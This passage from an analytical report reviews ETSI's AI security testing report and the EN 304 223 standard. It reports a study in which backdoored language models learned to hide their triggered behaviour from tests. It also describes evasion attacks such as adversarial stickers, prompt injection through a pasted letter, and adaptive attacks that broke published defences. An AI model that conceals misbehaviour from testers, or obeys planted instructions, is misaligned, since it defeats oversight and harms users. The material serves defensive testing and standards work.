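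The finished report covers less than ETSI had planned. In 2019 ETSI listed five topics: testing approaches, the testing of data, oracles (ways to decide whether an output is right), criteria for having tested enough, and test goals for security attributes. The report covers only the approaches, the oracles and the criteria. In the introduction ETSI recommends extending security tests to the training data, but the report describes no method for doing so. Its references don't include the threat ontology, on which the group had planned to base its tests.

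The missing test goals matter most, because without them a tester can't learn from the report which properties of a product to test. ETSI only defines the verdict, which is a fail if the test case reveals a vulnerability and a pass if it doesn't.

Some of the techniques come from ordinary software testing. In fuzzing, a program mutates existing inputs over and over and keeps the ones that provoke new behaviour. The largest group consists of 20 ways to generate adversarial examples, the altered inputs used in evasion. Twelve require full knowledge of the model and eight require none. The fast gradient sign method, from 2014, is the simplest of the first kind:

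$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x), y)\big)$$

The method changes the value of every pixel in the photograph $x$ by a small step $\epsilon$ in whichever direction increases the loss $L$. Testers measure the size of a change in several ways. $L_0$ is the number of altered values, $L_2$ is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any value.

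ETSI rates the techniques by computing effort, number of queries and quality of the examples, which could help a tester with a small budget. But the ratings need checking, because the table lists the query efficiency of a technique called Square Attack as low, while the text describes it as high.

All 20 techniques in the ETSI report are for evasion, so it has none for model extraction, membership inference, backdoors or prompt injection. Most of the techniques were developed on images, and the newest work the report cites dates from 2021. ETSI also limits the scope to single components and excludes tests of how they work together. A tester who examined only the model in Maria's assistant would not have noticed that the assistant could read her mailbox.

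### The oracle problem

A tester can check a payroll program by working out the correct salary and comparing it with the program's output. Developers use machine learning mostly where nobody could write down the rule, so testers often lack an expected answer, which ETSI calls the test oracle problem. For the car park, a person can read a number plate, so the problem is mainly the work of checking a million photographs. For a medical risk score or a summary of a report, there may be no single right answer.

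ETSI describes several substitute test oracles. A statistical oracle gives a probability instead of a verdict. If 2% of the cars in a town are foreign and the system reports 9% one afternoon, something is probably wrong, but the test can't show which readings are wrong. Another oracle checks for "not a number", the value a computer returns when a calculation breaks down. It is reliable but catches only numerical errors.

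Differential testing compares the system with a second one that does the same job and treats any disagreement as a suspected fault. ETSI points out that errors in the second system lead to false verdicts. A more serious problem is that adversarial examples often transfer between models. If a sticker fools two licence-plate readers in the same way, their outputs agree and the test misses the attack.

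Metamorphic testing does without a second system. The tester looks for a relation that has to hold between outputs, even if the outputs themselves are unknown. ETSI's example is the sine function, for which

$$\sin x = \sin(x + 2\pi)$$

whatever the value of $\sin x$. For the plate reader, the relation might be that a slightly darker photograph gives the same reading. This checks consistency and nothing else. A reader that returned "AB 123" for every car would pass.

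Adversarial testing depends on a similar relation. ETSI defines a perturbation as a "semantically meaningless modification of an input", so the correct answer stays the same and any change in the output counts as a failure. This works for invisible noise, but one short stroke can turn a 3 into an 8, and deleting the word "not" can reverse the meaning of an email. In such cases someone has to judge whether the change was meaningless, so the tester again faces the oracle problem of deciding which output is correct.

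Tests of chatbots are even harder to score. Testers commonly use a second language model as a judge of whether an answer breaks the rules, because people can't read hundreds of thousands of answers. Suppose the judge misses 10% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. If a chatbot gives 50 harmful answers in 1,000, the judge flags 64 answers, of which 45 are harmful and 19 are harmless. If the chatbot gives no harmful answers, the judge still flags 20. A tester can find the wrongly flagged answers by checking every flagged answer by hand, but that won't find the harmful answers the judge missed.

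### Coverage and when to stop

Testers of ordinary software often measure what share of the program's lines their tests have run. This measure is useless for a neural network, because processing a single photograph runs practically all the code. Researchers have therefore proposed counting neurons instead, the units that each compute one number from the numbers passed to them.

ETSI takes its first definition from Kexin Pei and colleagues. If $T$ is the set of test inputs, $N$ the set of neurons, $\phi(x,n)$ the value of neuron $n$ for input $x$, and $t$ a threshold, then

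$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\big|\{\,n \in N : \phi(x,n) > t \ \text{for all } x \in T\,\}\big|}{|N|}$$

As printed, the formula counts a neuron as covered only if it is activated "for all" test inputs, so adding tests can lower coverage but never raise it. Suppose a network has four neurons, and one photograph activates neurons 1 and 2 while another activates neurons 2 and 3. The first photograph alone gives 50% coverage. The two together activate three of the four neurons, which should give 75%, but the formula counts only neuron 2 and gives 25%. The definition makes sense if "for all" is changed to "for at least one", as in most of the other metrics in the same chapter.

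Another metric divides the range of values each neuron produced in training into $k$ equal sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. If a neuron's values ranged from 0 to 10 in training and $k$ is 5, tests that produce the values 1, 3 and 3.5 cover two of the five sections. Other metrics count values outside the training range, or measure how unusual the network's internal response to an input is compared with its responses in training.

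High coverage does not mean that a network resists attack. ETSI cites a 2019 study by Yizhen Dong and colleagues, whose title announces a "limited correlation" between coverage and robustness, and advises against relying on the coverage metrics alone. That leaves the tester without a reason to stop. ETSI's answer is to measure robustness directly, for instance by the Lipschitz constant, the smallest $K$ for which

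$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le K \,\|x - x'\|$$

for all pairs of inputs. A small $K$ means that small changes to the input can't change the output much. Unfortunately the constant is hard to compute, as ETSI concedes. The usual shortcut is to bound each layer separately and multiply. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, a bound too loose to reassure anyone. It also sits badly with a note in the report that the constant generally doesn't depend on the number of layers.

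ETSI also lists the CLEVER score, which it describes as a lower limit on the change needed to alter a classification. The score is a statistical estimate of that limit, and Ian Goodfellow showed in 2018 that it can be too high, so a supplier who quoted it as a guarantee would be overclaiming.

Even with an exact measure of robustness, testers would know when to stop only if somebody had decided how much robustness is enough. ETSI writes that testers need such a goal before they begin but doesn't suggest a value, and in practice the budget usually determines when they stop.

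### No failures in 1,000 trials

Statistics can at least say what a given amount of testing is worth. Suppose the plate reader has an unknown failure rate $p$, and a tester tries 1,000 photographs without finding an error. The probability of such a clean run is $(1-p)^{1000}$. The highest failure rate compatible with it, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

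$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003$$

If a car park's system reads 1,000 test photographs without an error, its failure rate could still be about 0.3%. At that rate, a car park that takes a million photographs a year could send up to 3,000 drivers somebody else's bill. After $n$ trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the tester would need about three million photographs, all read correctly. A single error in the first 1,000 would raise the limit from 0.3% to about 0.47%.

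This calculation requires independent trials that resemble real use. Fifty photographs each of 20 cars, all taken on one sunny morning, are closer to 20 trials than to 1,000, and with 20 trials the limit is 14%. The system must also stay the same. ETSI warns that self-learning systems can give different answers to the same input at different times, so their security can decline after the test.

Language models also vary because most of them pick each word partly at random, a cause the report doesn't mention. The same prompt can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next, even if nobody has changed the model. If an attack text works 5% of the time, a tester who tries it once will probably miss it. The tester would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once.

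### When an attacker chooses the inputs

The 0.3% limit is a statement about photographs that arrive by chance. Let $D$ be the ordinary mix of photographs and $B$ the set that the system misreads. The test estimates

$$p = \Pr_{x \sim D}(x \in B)$$

An attacker doesn't draw inputs from $D$. Suppose one sticker makes the system misread any plate, and such stickers appear by accident on one car in ten million. A test with 1,000 photographs will almost certainly miss it. The estimate of $p$ would be correct, but for a driver who knows about the sticker, the failure rate is close to 100%. Running more trials would hardly help, because they would also be drawn from $D$.

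An attacker who can easily make many attempts can find a failure just by submitting random inputs. If the true failure rate is one in 10,000, then 30,000 random inputs have a 95% chance of including at least one that fails, which the attacker can then reuse.

Testers can also run attacks themselves. If 1,000 independent attempts with one technique all fail, the same formula gives an upper limit of about 0.3% on that technique's success rate. This limit does not apply to other techniques. Defences have repeatedly failed because their inventors tested them against existing attacks, and later attackers designed new ones for those specific defences.

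| Study | Defences examined | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018 | Nine defences for image classifiers from one conference | Six broken completely and one in part |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 defences for classifiers | All circumvented |
| Nasr and colleagues, October 2025 | 12 defences for language models | Most broken in over 90% of attempts |

In the 2020 study, most of the defences' inventors had already tried to test against adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account, but they hadn't tried hard enough or had made mistakes in the attack. *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Milad Nasr and colleagues, examined defences against prompt injection and against attempts to get forbidden answers. The papers that introduced these defences had mostly reported success rates near zero for attackers, but both automated searches and human attackers beat the defences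 once they could adjust to them.

These researchers had more time, knowledge and computing power than most criminals, so a defence that lengthens an attack from a minute to a week may still be worth buying. A driver won't spend a week trying to avoid a five-euro parking charge, for example. The limits on most criminals matter less where one person can find the trick and sell it to thousands. A success rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how much effort the attackers made. If they succeeded in 2% of attempts after a month with full access to the model, the defence is good, but the same rate is almost meaningless if they only copied 50 known prompts from a website.

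ETSI's report gives little help here. Its reference list includes *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 guide by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that strongly recommends adaptive attacks, but ETSI draws on it for a remark about the settings of one technique. ETSI also argues that testers may reasonably build a database of adversarial examples, since these often transfer between models. Such a database is useful for checking that an update hasn't reintroduced an old vulnerability. Using it as the main test would repeat the mistake made with the broken defences, because a supplier could train the model on those examples. ETSI seems aware of this danger, since it asks testers in a note to make sure that a system isn't built to recognise the test examples and behave differently for them.

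### What a certificate guarantees

One way out of this race is to prove that no attack of a certain kind can succeed, whoever invents it. A robustness certificate for a photograph $x$ with radius $r$ states that

$$\|x' - x\|_2 \le r \quad\Rightarrow\quad F(x') = F(x)$$

where $F$ is the classification. ETSI includes this property, as "local adversarial robustness", among its stop criteria. ISO and IEC deal with it in their 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks. The first part, which Portail Qualité's *Trustworthy AI* (2024) lists among the published documents, is a technical report from 2021 that sorts the methods into statistical, formal and empirical ones. The second, from 2023, is a standard on the use of formal methods.

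Exact proofs work for small networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. Such methods cannot prove anything comparable about a model with billions of parameters.

Randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues developed into a practical method in 2019, scales much better. The system adds random noise to the photograph many times, classifies every noisy copy and gives the most frequent answer. If at least a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies, more than half, get that answer, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, then the answer is certain to stay the same within the radius

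$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, with $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.84$, the radius is about 0.5. The intuition is that a small change to the photograph moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so a large majority can't turn into a minority. Since the system has to estimate $p_A$ from a sample, the certificate itself has a small chance of being wrong. Cohen's group set it at 0.1% per image.

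On ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes of image, the best model from Cohen's group was both correct and certified at a radius of 0.5 for 49% of the test images. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reached 71% by first removing the noise with a separate, ready-made model. For the other 29%, the system was wrong or had no guarantee at that radius. Certification also takes a lot of computation. Cohen's group used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took almost two minutes on one graphics processor. At that speed, a car park could perhaps certify a sample of photographs, but not every car at the barrier.

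A radius of 0.5 is also very small. A typical ImageNet input consists of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. Spread evenly, a change of 0.5 comes to about 0.0013 per number, which is less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. Now put a sticker of 20 × 20 pixels on the plate and let it change each of its 1,200 values by 0.5. The distance is

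$$0.5 \times \sqrt{1200} \approx 17$$

which is about 35 times the certified radius. The certificate remains true and the driver still doesn't pay.

A certificate also does not guarantee that the answer is right. A misread photograph can have a valid certificate, which then guarantees that nearby photographs get the same wrong reading. The Shadow Attack, one of the techniques on ETSI's list, exploits this. It makes changes that are large by the $L_2$ measure but look natural to a person, and produces a misclassified image with a strong certificate. A buyer who took the certificate as a sign that the reading was trustworthy would be worse off than without it.

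Certificates are useful where engineers can describe the attacker's options by a distance, as with small disturbances in a sensor signal. They don't suit prompt injection, because a hidden instruction may be one line or ten pages long, and nobody has a measure of distance that separates harmless text from an attack.

### Testing for backdoors

Since ordinary test inputs don't contain a backdoor's trigger, a tester would have to guess it. Trying all possible triggers is feasible only for the shortest ones. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has $50{,}000^3$, or 125 trillion, possible triggers of three tokens. At a million tests per second, trying them all would take four years. Trying all triggers of four tokens would take about 200,000 years.

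Testers therefore look for traces that a trigger leaves. A trigger works on almost any input, so one small change must push most images into the same class. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 tool by Bolun Wang and colleagues, finds the smallest patch that moves images into each class and reports any class for which the patch is suspiciously small. It works for simple triggers like those Gu's group used in BadNets, but is less suited to large triggers or ones that depend on the meaning of a text.

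A tester who finds such a patch still can't tell from the model's answers whether somebody planted it or training produced it by accident. ETSI describes universal perturbations, single changes that fool even a clean model on almost any input. A driver can use the patch at the car park in either case, but an investigation of the supplier would need to establish its origin.

ETSI's coverage metrics could even mislead a tester here. Testers use several of them to find neuron values outside the range seen in training. If the attacker poisoned the training data, that data contained the trigger, so the values the trigger produces lie inside that range.

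In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that nobody can detect in any practical amount of time by querying the model. This rules out a general test that could show that any given model is free of backdoors through queries alone. The proof uses a special construction based on digital signatures, so it doesn't show that ordinary backdoors are undetectable. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2024 that when they trained backdoored language models on inputs that provoked the bad behaviour, some of them learned to recognise the real trigger more precisely, so the behaviour no longer appeared in tests but remained in the model.

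A clean result therefore shows only that the model probably has no backdoor of the types the tester looked for. Someone who needs more assurance has to rely on provenance records, despite their gaps.

### Should a standard fix the test, a threshold or the duty?

A standards body can prescribe a particular test, set a result that the product must reach, or only require that someone test it. ETSI's European Standard requires testing but does not specify a method or a threshold.

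A prescribed test is cheap and fair. Every supplier knows what to expect, two laboratories get similar results, and a buyer can compare products. Such tests have worked well for products like fire doors, where the hazard doesn't change in response to the test. But attackers of AI systems study the test procedure, and so do suppliers who want to pass. After a few years, a fixed set of adversarial examples would show mainly which suppliers had trained on it. ETSI's own list of techniques is already dated, which suggests how quickly a prescribed test could fall behind.

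A threshold leaves the method open and forces suppliers to improve the product, whatever they write in their documentation. It also gives testers the stopping point that ETSI's report lacks. But a success rate depends on the strength of the attack. If the standard allows attackers to succeed in at most 5% of attempts, a supplier can comply most easily by hiring a weak attacker. A threshold works better for certificates, where the result doesn't depend on the tester's skill, and for ordinary accuracy, where the statistics hold. Somebody still has to choose the number, and a certified radius that makes sense for a medical scanner may be meaningless for a camera in a car park.

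A requirement to test is the easiest to agree on and stays applicable the longest. A supplier can apply it to prompt injection today and to a new attack next year without waiting for a revision of the standard. Its weakness is that it doesn't specify how thorough the test must be, so a supplier can meet it by trying ten old prompts.

The duty seems to be the best choice for now, with fixed rules for what the test report has to contain. The report should give the version tested, the tester's access to the model, the number of attempts and hours, whether the attacks took the defences into account, how the tester decided which outputs were failures, and everything the tester found. A car park operator could then see that one supplier's "no vulnerabilities" came from two hours of testing and another's from two months. Suppliers would probably object that detailed findings help attackers, which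 is a fair reason to show them only to the buyer and the assessor. A fixed test is a good additional minimum requirement, as long as nobody treats passing it as sufficient.

MTS has produced material that could support such rules. In *ETSI publishes technical report on testing AI and ML systems*, the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS describes TR 103 910, which it wrote within MTS with the University of Göttingen and Germany's Federal Network Agency. The report contains metrics for correctness, robustness, freedom from bias and security, so it is broader than the committee's report on security tests. It also recommends risk-based testing, in which testers put most of their effort where failures are most likely or would do the most harm.

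### Conformity with EN 304 223

Conformance came late in ETSI's work on AI. ETSI (2025) divides its AI activities into 12 areas and says that in mid-2023 it could not claim strong involvement in two of them, one of which was "KPIs and conformance". By May 2025, its MTS committee was taking up conformance testing.

The European Standard refers readers to a separate ETSI specification, TS 104 216, for guidance on evaluating AI systems against its provisions. The standard is dated December 2025 and mentions the specification as though it already existed. In January 2026, *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, a notice from the British technology industry association techUK, described the specification as still in development. At that point, a supplier who wanted to show conformity had the requirements but no agreed account of what counted as evidence. The specification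 is only an informative reference, so a supplier can conform to the standard without using it.

The limits of security testing matter more for some provisions than for others. In explaining why ETSI doesn't write requirements for ethics, Cadzow lists its criteria for a good requirement, one of which is that there should be "clear and obvious means" of demonstrating compliance. A provision that developers test a system before release meets this criterion, because a dated test report shows that they did. But an assessor can't use a test report to demonstrate compliance with the provision that systems withstand adversarial attacks, for the same reasons that the defences in Nasr's study looked safe, and would have to settle for evidence that the developers made a serious attempt.

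CEN and CENELEC are working on the same difficulty in their draft standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems, *prEN 18282*. It is meant to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a technical or organisational measure adequately achieves its goal for a given vulnerability. The draft went out for national comment on 7 May 2026, and its catalogue entry gives January 2027 as the publication date. If the criteria turn out to be specific, an assessor could check whether the car park's supplier had a suitable defence against altered plates without having to prove that it will stop every sticker.

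## From description to requirement: EN 304 223 and the EU AI Act

ETSI's European Standard on AI security, EN 304 223, is 16 pages long, and all its requirements fit on six of them. It covers AI systems meant for deployment, including generative AI, but not systems that academics build only for research. ETSI groups the requirements under 13 principles, such as "Secure the supply chain", each with two to nine numbered provisions.

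Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* counts 72 "trackable principles", meaning the provisions of EN 304 223. Only 49 of them contain a "shall", and a supplier can conform to the standard without following the other 23.

| Phase | Principles | Provisions | With a "shall" | "Should" only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1–4: awareness, design, threats and risks, human responsibility | 26 | 18 | 8 |
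| Secure development | 5–9: assets, infrastructure, supply chain, documentation, testing | 31 | 22 | 9 |
| Secure deployment | 10: communication with users | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Secure maintenance | 11–12: updates, monitoring | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Secure end of life | 13: disposal of data and models | 2 | 2 | 0 |

All six provisions on the supply chain are binding, but only two of the six on testing and one of the four on monitoring are. A company that runs an AI system must keep logs, for example, but ETSI only recommends that it analyse them. This is a weak point, because a change in a model's behaviour is often the only sign that it has been poisoned.

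Most of the duties fall on developers, who create or adapt a model or system; system operators, who run it in their own infrastructure; and data custodians, who control who may use the data. One company can belong to all three groups. The other two groups, end-users and "affected entities", mainly receive protection. ETSI defines affected entities as people and technologies that are "not directly affected" by AI systems or their decisions. Taken literally, this excludes a bank customer whose loan application an AI system has refused. ETSI presumably meant people who are affected without using the system.

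### What an auditor could check

An auditor can verify some provisions in minutes and others hardly at all.

| Provision | What an auditor could check | What an auditor could not check |
|---|---|---|
| Developers "shall release cryptographic hashes for model components" they share | Whether the published hash matches the file | Whether the file was clean when the developer hashed it |
| Developers and operators "shall follow secure software supply chain processes" | Whether they have a process and staff follow it | Whether the process is good enough, since ETSI doesn't name one |
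| They "shall re-run evaluations on released models" they intend to use | Whether dated results exist | Whether these were the right evaluations, or what result should have ruled the model out |
| Developers shall ensure that released systems "have been tested as part of a security assessment process" | Whether there is a test report | Whether the testers tried hard enough |
| A system may have permissions on other systems "only … as required for functionality" | Whether each permission serves a stated function | What a vague function, such as "help with email", requires |
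| Developers who offer an interface to customers "shall apply controls that mitigate attacks" | Whether the system blocks a flood of queries | Whether the limit is low enough to stop an attack |

*Assessing High-Risk Systems* (2025), a framework for verifying compliance with the AI Act, distinguishes checks on controls from tests and sorts both by whether they examine data, a model, a process or the final product. An auditor could test the hashes and the query limit directly, but would mostly inspect controls and paperwork for the other four provisions in the table. These inspections are still worth doing because the auditor can ask, for example, why an email assistant has permission to delete files.

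The provision on hashes describes them as a way for others to verify the "authenticity" of a component, but that would take a signature, which ETSI doesn't require.

The query limit has a similar gap, because ETSI sets no number. A limit of 10,000 queries a day would stop some attempts to copy the model, but not an evasion attack that needs fewer than 1,000.

ETSI requires developers to document where they got public training data. It also says they "should" record the web address and time of each download, which is one of the most useful supply-chain measures but only a recommendation. Suppose a developer learns that an attacker bought an expired domain on 3 March and replaced its pictures. With the addresses and times, the developer can list every picture it downloaded from that domain after 3 March. A developer who recorded only "images from the public web" can't identify those pictures,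 but may well have met the binding requirement.

### A hospital's chatbot

ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a 74-page technical report, gives examples of how to meet each provision. In one scenario, a hospital uses an outside company's language model to build a chatbot for general health advice and appointments. Under ETSI's definitions, the hospital is both a developer and a system operator, and presumably the data custodian for its patients' data. The company that made the model is also a developer, and the patients are end-users.

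For the training provisions, ETSI suggests that staff at an organisation like this learn about personal data, leaks of confidential information, hallucinations (plausible but false answers) and the danger of relying too much on the chatbot. Engineers would also learn secure coding, and the head of security how to respond to incidents. ETSI recommends OWASP's list of ten risks for language-model applications as course material.

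Next, the hospital has to limit the chatbot's permissions. To book appointments, the chatbot needs to see free slots and enter a name, but it doesn't need medical records. Suppose a patient pastes in a letter that contains a hidden instruction to list tomorrow's patients. If the chatbot can see only free slots, it has no names to disclose, even if it follows the instruction. The provision therefore helps against prompt injection even when nobody recognises the injected text.

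Other provisions are harder to apply. If a developer can't resolve a threat, it has to tell the system operator, who has to tell the end-users. Nobody has a complete defence against prompt injection, so the hospital would apparently have to warn its patients about it. Few patients would know what to do with such a warning, and a detailed one could help an attacker.

The hospital also has to announce when it plans to update a model. This is easy if the hospital itself switches to a new model, but the outside company might change the model without asking, in which case the hospital had no plan to announce. ETSI requires the company to report security updates. For other changes, it only recommends that developers support their customers, for example by offering a preview or keeping several versions available.

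Finally, the hospital has to log what the system and its users do. Patients will ask about pregnancies, addictions and infections, so the log will contain sensitive data that the hospital has to protect. ETSI reminds all the groups that they may have data protection obligations but doesn't explain in the standard how to reconcile them with logging.

An auditor could confirm that the hospital trained its staff, restricted the chatbot and kept its records, but not that the health advice is correct, because no provision requires it to be. The hospital only has to explain the chatbot's limitations and how it might fail.

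The guide also does not help determine whether the hospital has done enough, because ETSI excludes checking conformity from the guide's scope and allows suppliers to use solutions other than those it describes. The guide does clarify that "regularly" can mean anything from continuously, where the risk is high, to once a year, where it is low.

### From British guidelines to a European Standard

The text began outside ETSI. In November 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), its US counterpart CISA and partners in other countries published guidelines for secure AI system development. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023), which also published them, describes the main audience as providers of AI systems that use a hosted model or an external interface, a description that fits the hospital well. At least six of ETSI's 13 principles have almost the same headings as sections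 of the guidelines. For example, "Document your data, models and prompts" became "Document data, models and prompts".

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) then turned the guidelines into a voluntary code. According to DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, 80% of respondents to a consultation between May and August 2024 supported the plan, and support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. DSIT published the final code in January 2025. In the *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which DSIT commissioned, Sotiropoulos announced that the code would be the basis for ETSI's technical specification TS 104 223. ETSI published that specification in April 2025 and its own guide in May. The opening sentence of ETSI's guide is almost identical to the one Sotiropoulos had written.

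EN 304 223 still refers to the British code it came from. It explains that end-users have their own category because, under "the voluntary Code", others should inform and protect them. The standard neither includes nor identifies this code, so a reader who doesn't know the British document can't tell what the phrase refers to.

In September 2025 ETSI sent a draft European Standard to the national standards organisations for comment and a vote. The vote closed on 8 December, and ETSI adopted the standard the same day. The national organisations probably sent no technical comments, since even one would have forced the drafters to meet again. Estonia's standards body put the text into force on 31 December, and Slovenia's published it a week later. The other national organisations had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it.

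AI News (2026) reported on 15 January, the day of ETSI's announcement, that EN 304 223 was the first "globally applicable" European Standard for AI cybersecurity. Companies anywhere can use it, but only the national organisations participating in the European system have to adopt it.

ETSI kept the wording of all 72 provisions from the technical specification. It renamed one chapter, rewrote the scope slightly and mentioned a planned specification on conformity assessment. The biggest change was to the references. In April 2025 ETSI had listed 21 outside works as normative, which under its own rules meant they were needed to apply the specification. They included frameworks from Google and Cisco, a provisional document from OpenAI, and both the final version and a superseded draft of NIST's risk framework. A small company could not reasonably have been expected to apply all of these together.

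In the European Standard, the same 21 works are only informative, and there are no normative references. A supplier can now find every requirement in one free document, but the vague provisions have no normative reference to clarify them. If ETSI had kept one precise normative reference for "secure software supply chain processes", an auditor would know which processes to look for.

Simple mistakes also remained after the vote. One provision refers readers to the infrastructure clause for rules on open source, but that clause has none.

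### Did ETSI's reports shape the requirements?

ETSI's members had spent more than five years describing the security problem before ETSI published the specification. If those descriptions shaped the requirements, the specification's references, definitions and choice of threats should show it.

EN 304 223 cites 25 works, of which only two are ETSI's own: the guide and the planned specification on conformity assessment. It cites neither version of ETSI's problem statement and none of ETSI's documents on threats, data supply, countermeasures or testing. For ten of its 13 principles, it refers readers to OWASP's AI Exchange instead. It also cites the 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy, which NIST had replaced nine months before the standard was published.

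In the guide, ETSI lists its reports on data supply, countermeasures and testing among the documents with which the guide "aligns", but omits the problem statement and the threat ontology. ETSI refers readers who want a complete taxonomy of threats to OWASP, MITRE or NIST.

Cadzow (2025) described the ontology as a common terminology for AI, aligned with CEN and ISO. But in EN 304 223, ETSI doesn't define "threat", "threat agent", "weakness" or "vulnerability", although these are the ontology's central terms and the standard refers repeatedly to threats and vulnerabilities. ETSI defines an AI system as an engineered system that produces outputs such as forecasts or decisions for objectives set by people. This closely follows ISO/IEC 22989 rather than using the definition of AI from ETSI's problem statement.

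The ontology might have prevented at least one inconsistency in the standard. ETSI defines data poisoning as a type of adversarial attack, and an adversarial attack as the use of "specially crafted inputs". But it defines input data as the data for which a system calculates an output. By these definitions, poisoned training data are not input data, so poisoning isn't an adversarial attack. A supplier could therefore argue that the provision requiring systems to withstand "adversarial AI attacks" doesn't cover poisoning.

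The match between threats and provisions is better.

| Threat | In ETSI's earlier documents | In EN 304 223 |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | A main subject of the problem statement and the data supply report | Named in several provisions |
| Evasion | A main subject of the problem statement and the testing report | Covered by the duty to withstand adversarial attacks |
| Model extraction | Described as reverse engineering | Covered by controls on interfaces and checks of outputs |
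| Model inversion and membership inference | Described | Named in a recommendation on threat modelling |
| Backdoors | One of the main attack types | Never named; the duty to re-run evaluations may catch some |
| Prompt injection | Missing from the problem statement | Named in the introduction but in no provision |
| Inputs that slow a system down | Denial of service is in the threat tree | Not named; limits on access and recovery plans help |
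| Biased data without an attacker | Discussed at length | Absent |

Two of these rows are evidence against the reports having influenced the standard. ETSI devoted much of its early work to backdoors, but the word doesn't appear in the standard. The standard does mention prompt injection, which even the 2025 edition of the problem statement leaves out. The same sentence lists "model obfuscation", a term ETSI never explains. DSIT's code lists the same risks.

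The overlap in the other rows proves little, because every major taxonomy includes poisoning, evasion and extraction. The overlap on hashes proves little either, because any security engineer would recommend them for data, as ETSI did in 2021. More distinctive proposals from the 2021 report, such as retraining on trusted data or protecting the random seeds, didn't become provisions.

ETSI changed its position on explainability. It placed the subject mostly outside security in the problem statement, but in the standard it recommends, under a security principle, that developers make outputs explainable so that people can assess them.

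The reports could still have had an influence that the text doesn't show. The NCSC was a founding member of ETSI's group in 2019, and its staff may have learned from the discussions there before the NCSC led the work on the guidelines and reviewed drafts of the implementation guide. The group's problem statement also came out three years before the guidelines. But the published documents aren't enough to establish this influence, and all the content that can be traced comes from the British texts. ETSI's committee contributed the procedure that turned a national code into a European Standard, which was useful but didn't require a threat ontology.

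### Article 15 of the AI Act

A company can follow EN 304 223 perfectly and still have to prove that it complies with European law. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life cycle. They have to resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, suppliers must take measures against the following:

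- manipulation of the training data ("data poisoning");
- manipulation of pre-trained components used in training ("model poisoning");
- inputs designed to make the model err ("adversarial examples" or "model evasion");
- attacks on confidentiality;
- flaws in the model.

The Act adds a third meaning of "model poisoning" to those of ETSI and NIST. To comply with the law, a supplier would have to protect against a tampered pre-trained model, even if its engineers understand the term differently.

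In one respect ETSI's wording is stricter than the law. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of security, but ETSI requires developers and operators to ensure that systems are designed to withstand adversarial attacks, without qualification. No current language model can withstand every such attack, and ETSI concedes in another provision that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite all controls. An auditor would probably have to read "withstand" as "withstand reasonably well", which would make ETSI's requirement no stricter than the Act's.

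The duties apply only to high-risk systems. The hospital's chatbot is probably not high-risk as long as it only gives general advice and books appointments. It would be high-risk if the hospital also let it decide which emergency patients to treat first, because the Act lists emergency triage among the high-risk uses.

Most duties for high-risk AI were originally due to apply from August 2026. The EU postponed them with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported. The earlier date applies to uses the Act itself lists, such as triage and recruitment, and the later one to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

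### No presumption without a citation

In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the standards that support these duties. The JRC, the Commission's research service, said in 2024 that the request covers ten aspects of AI. It also reported that the work was slower than expected because committees found it hard to agree even on which projects they needed and what the scope of each should be. ETSI's members had also found it hard to agree on the definition of an attack.

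The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is still a draft. If CEN and CENELEC publish it in January 2027 as planned, the Commission will have about ten months to assess the text and cite it in the Official Journal before the first high-risk duties apply.

In its gap analysis TR 104 065, ETSI (2025) compares the Act with its work programme and states that its committee had started no work specifically to answer the Commission's request. EN 304 223 came from the committee's own programme, so it has neither the request nor the citation that a harmonised standard needs. The Estonian catalogue entry for the standard accordingly lists "None" under "Directives or regulations".

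To see what difference a citation makes, suppose two companies sell triage systems in 2028. One follows EN 304 223, and the other follows a cited version of prEN 18282. If an authority asks about security, the second company can point to its standard, and the authority has to presume that the product complies with the parts of Article 15 that the standard covers. The first company has to explain, measure by measure, how its product satisfies the Act. Its work under EN 304 223 will supply much of the evidence, but the authority can find that evidence insufficient.

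ETSI's gap analysis is more optimistic than this. It suggests that Article 15 "may be met by the reports/specifications" of ETSI's security committee, citing the committee's security requirements and its reports on countermeasures and hardware. A specification can help a supplier comply, but a report contains no requirements, so it's hard to see how anyone could meet a legal duty with one. ETSI may have meant only that the documents cover the same subjects as Article 15.

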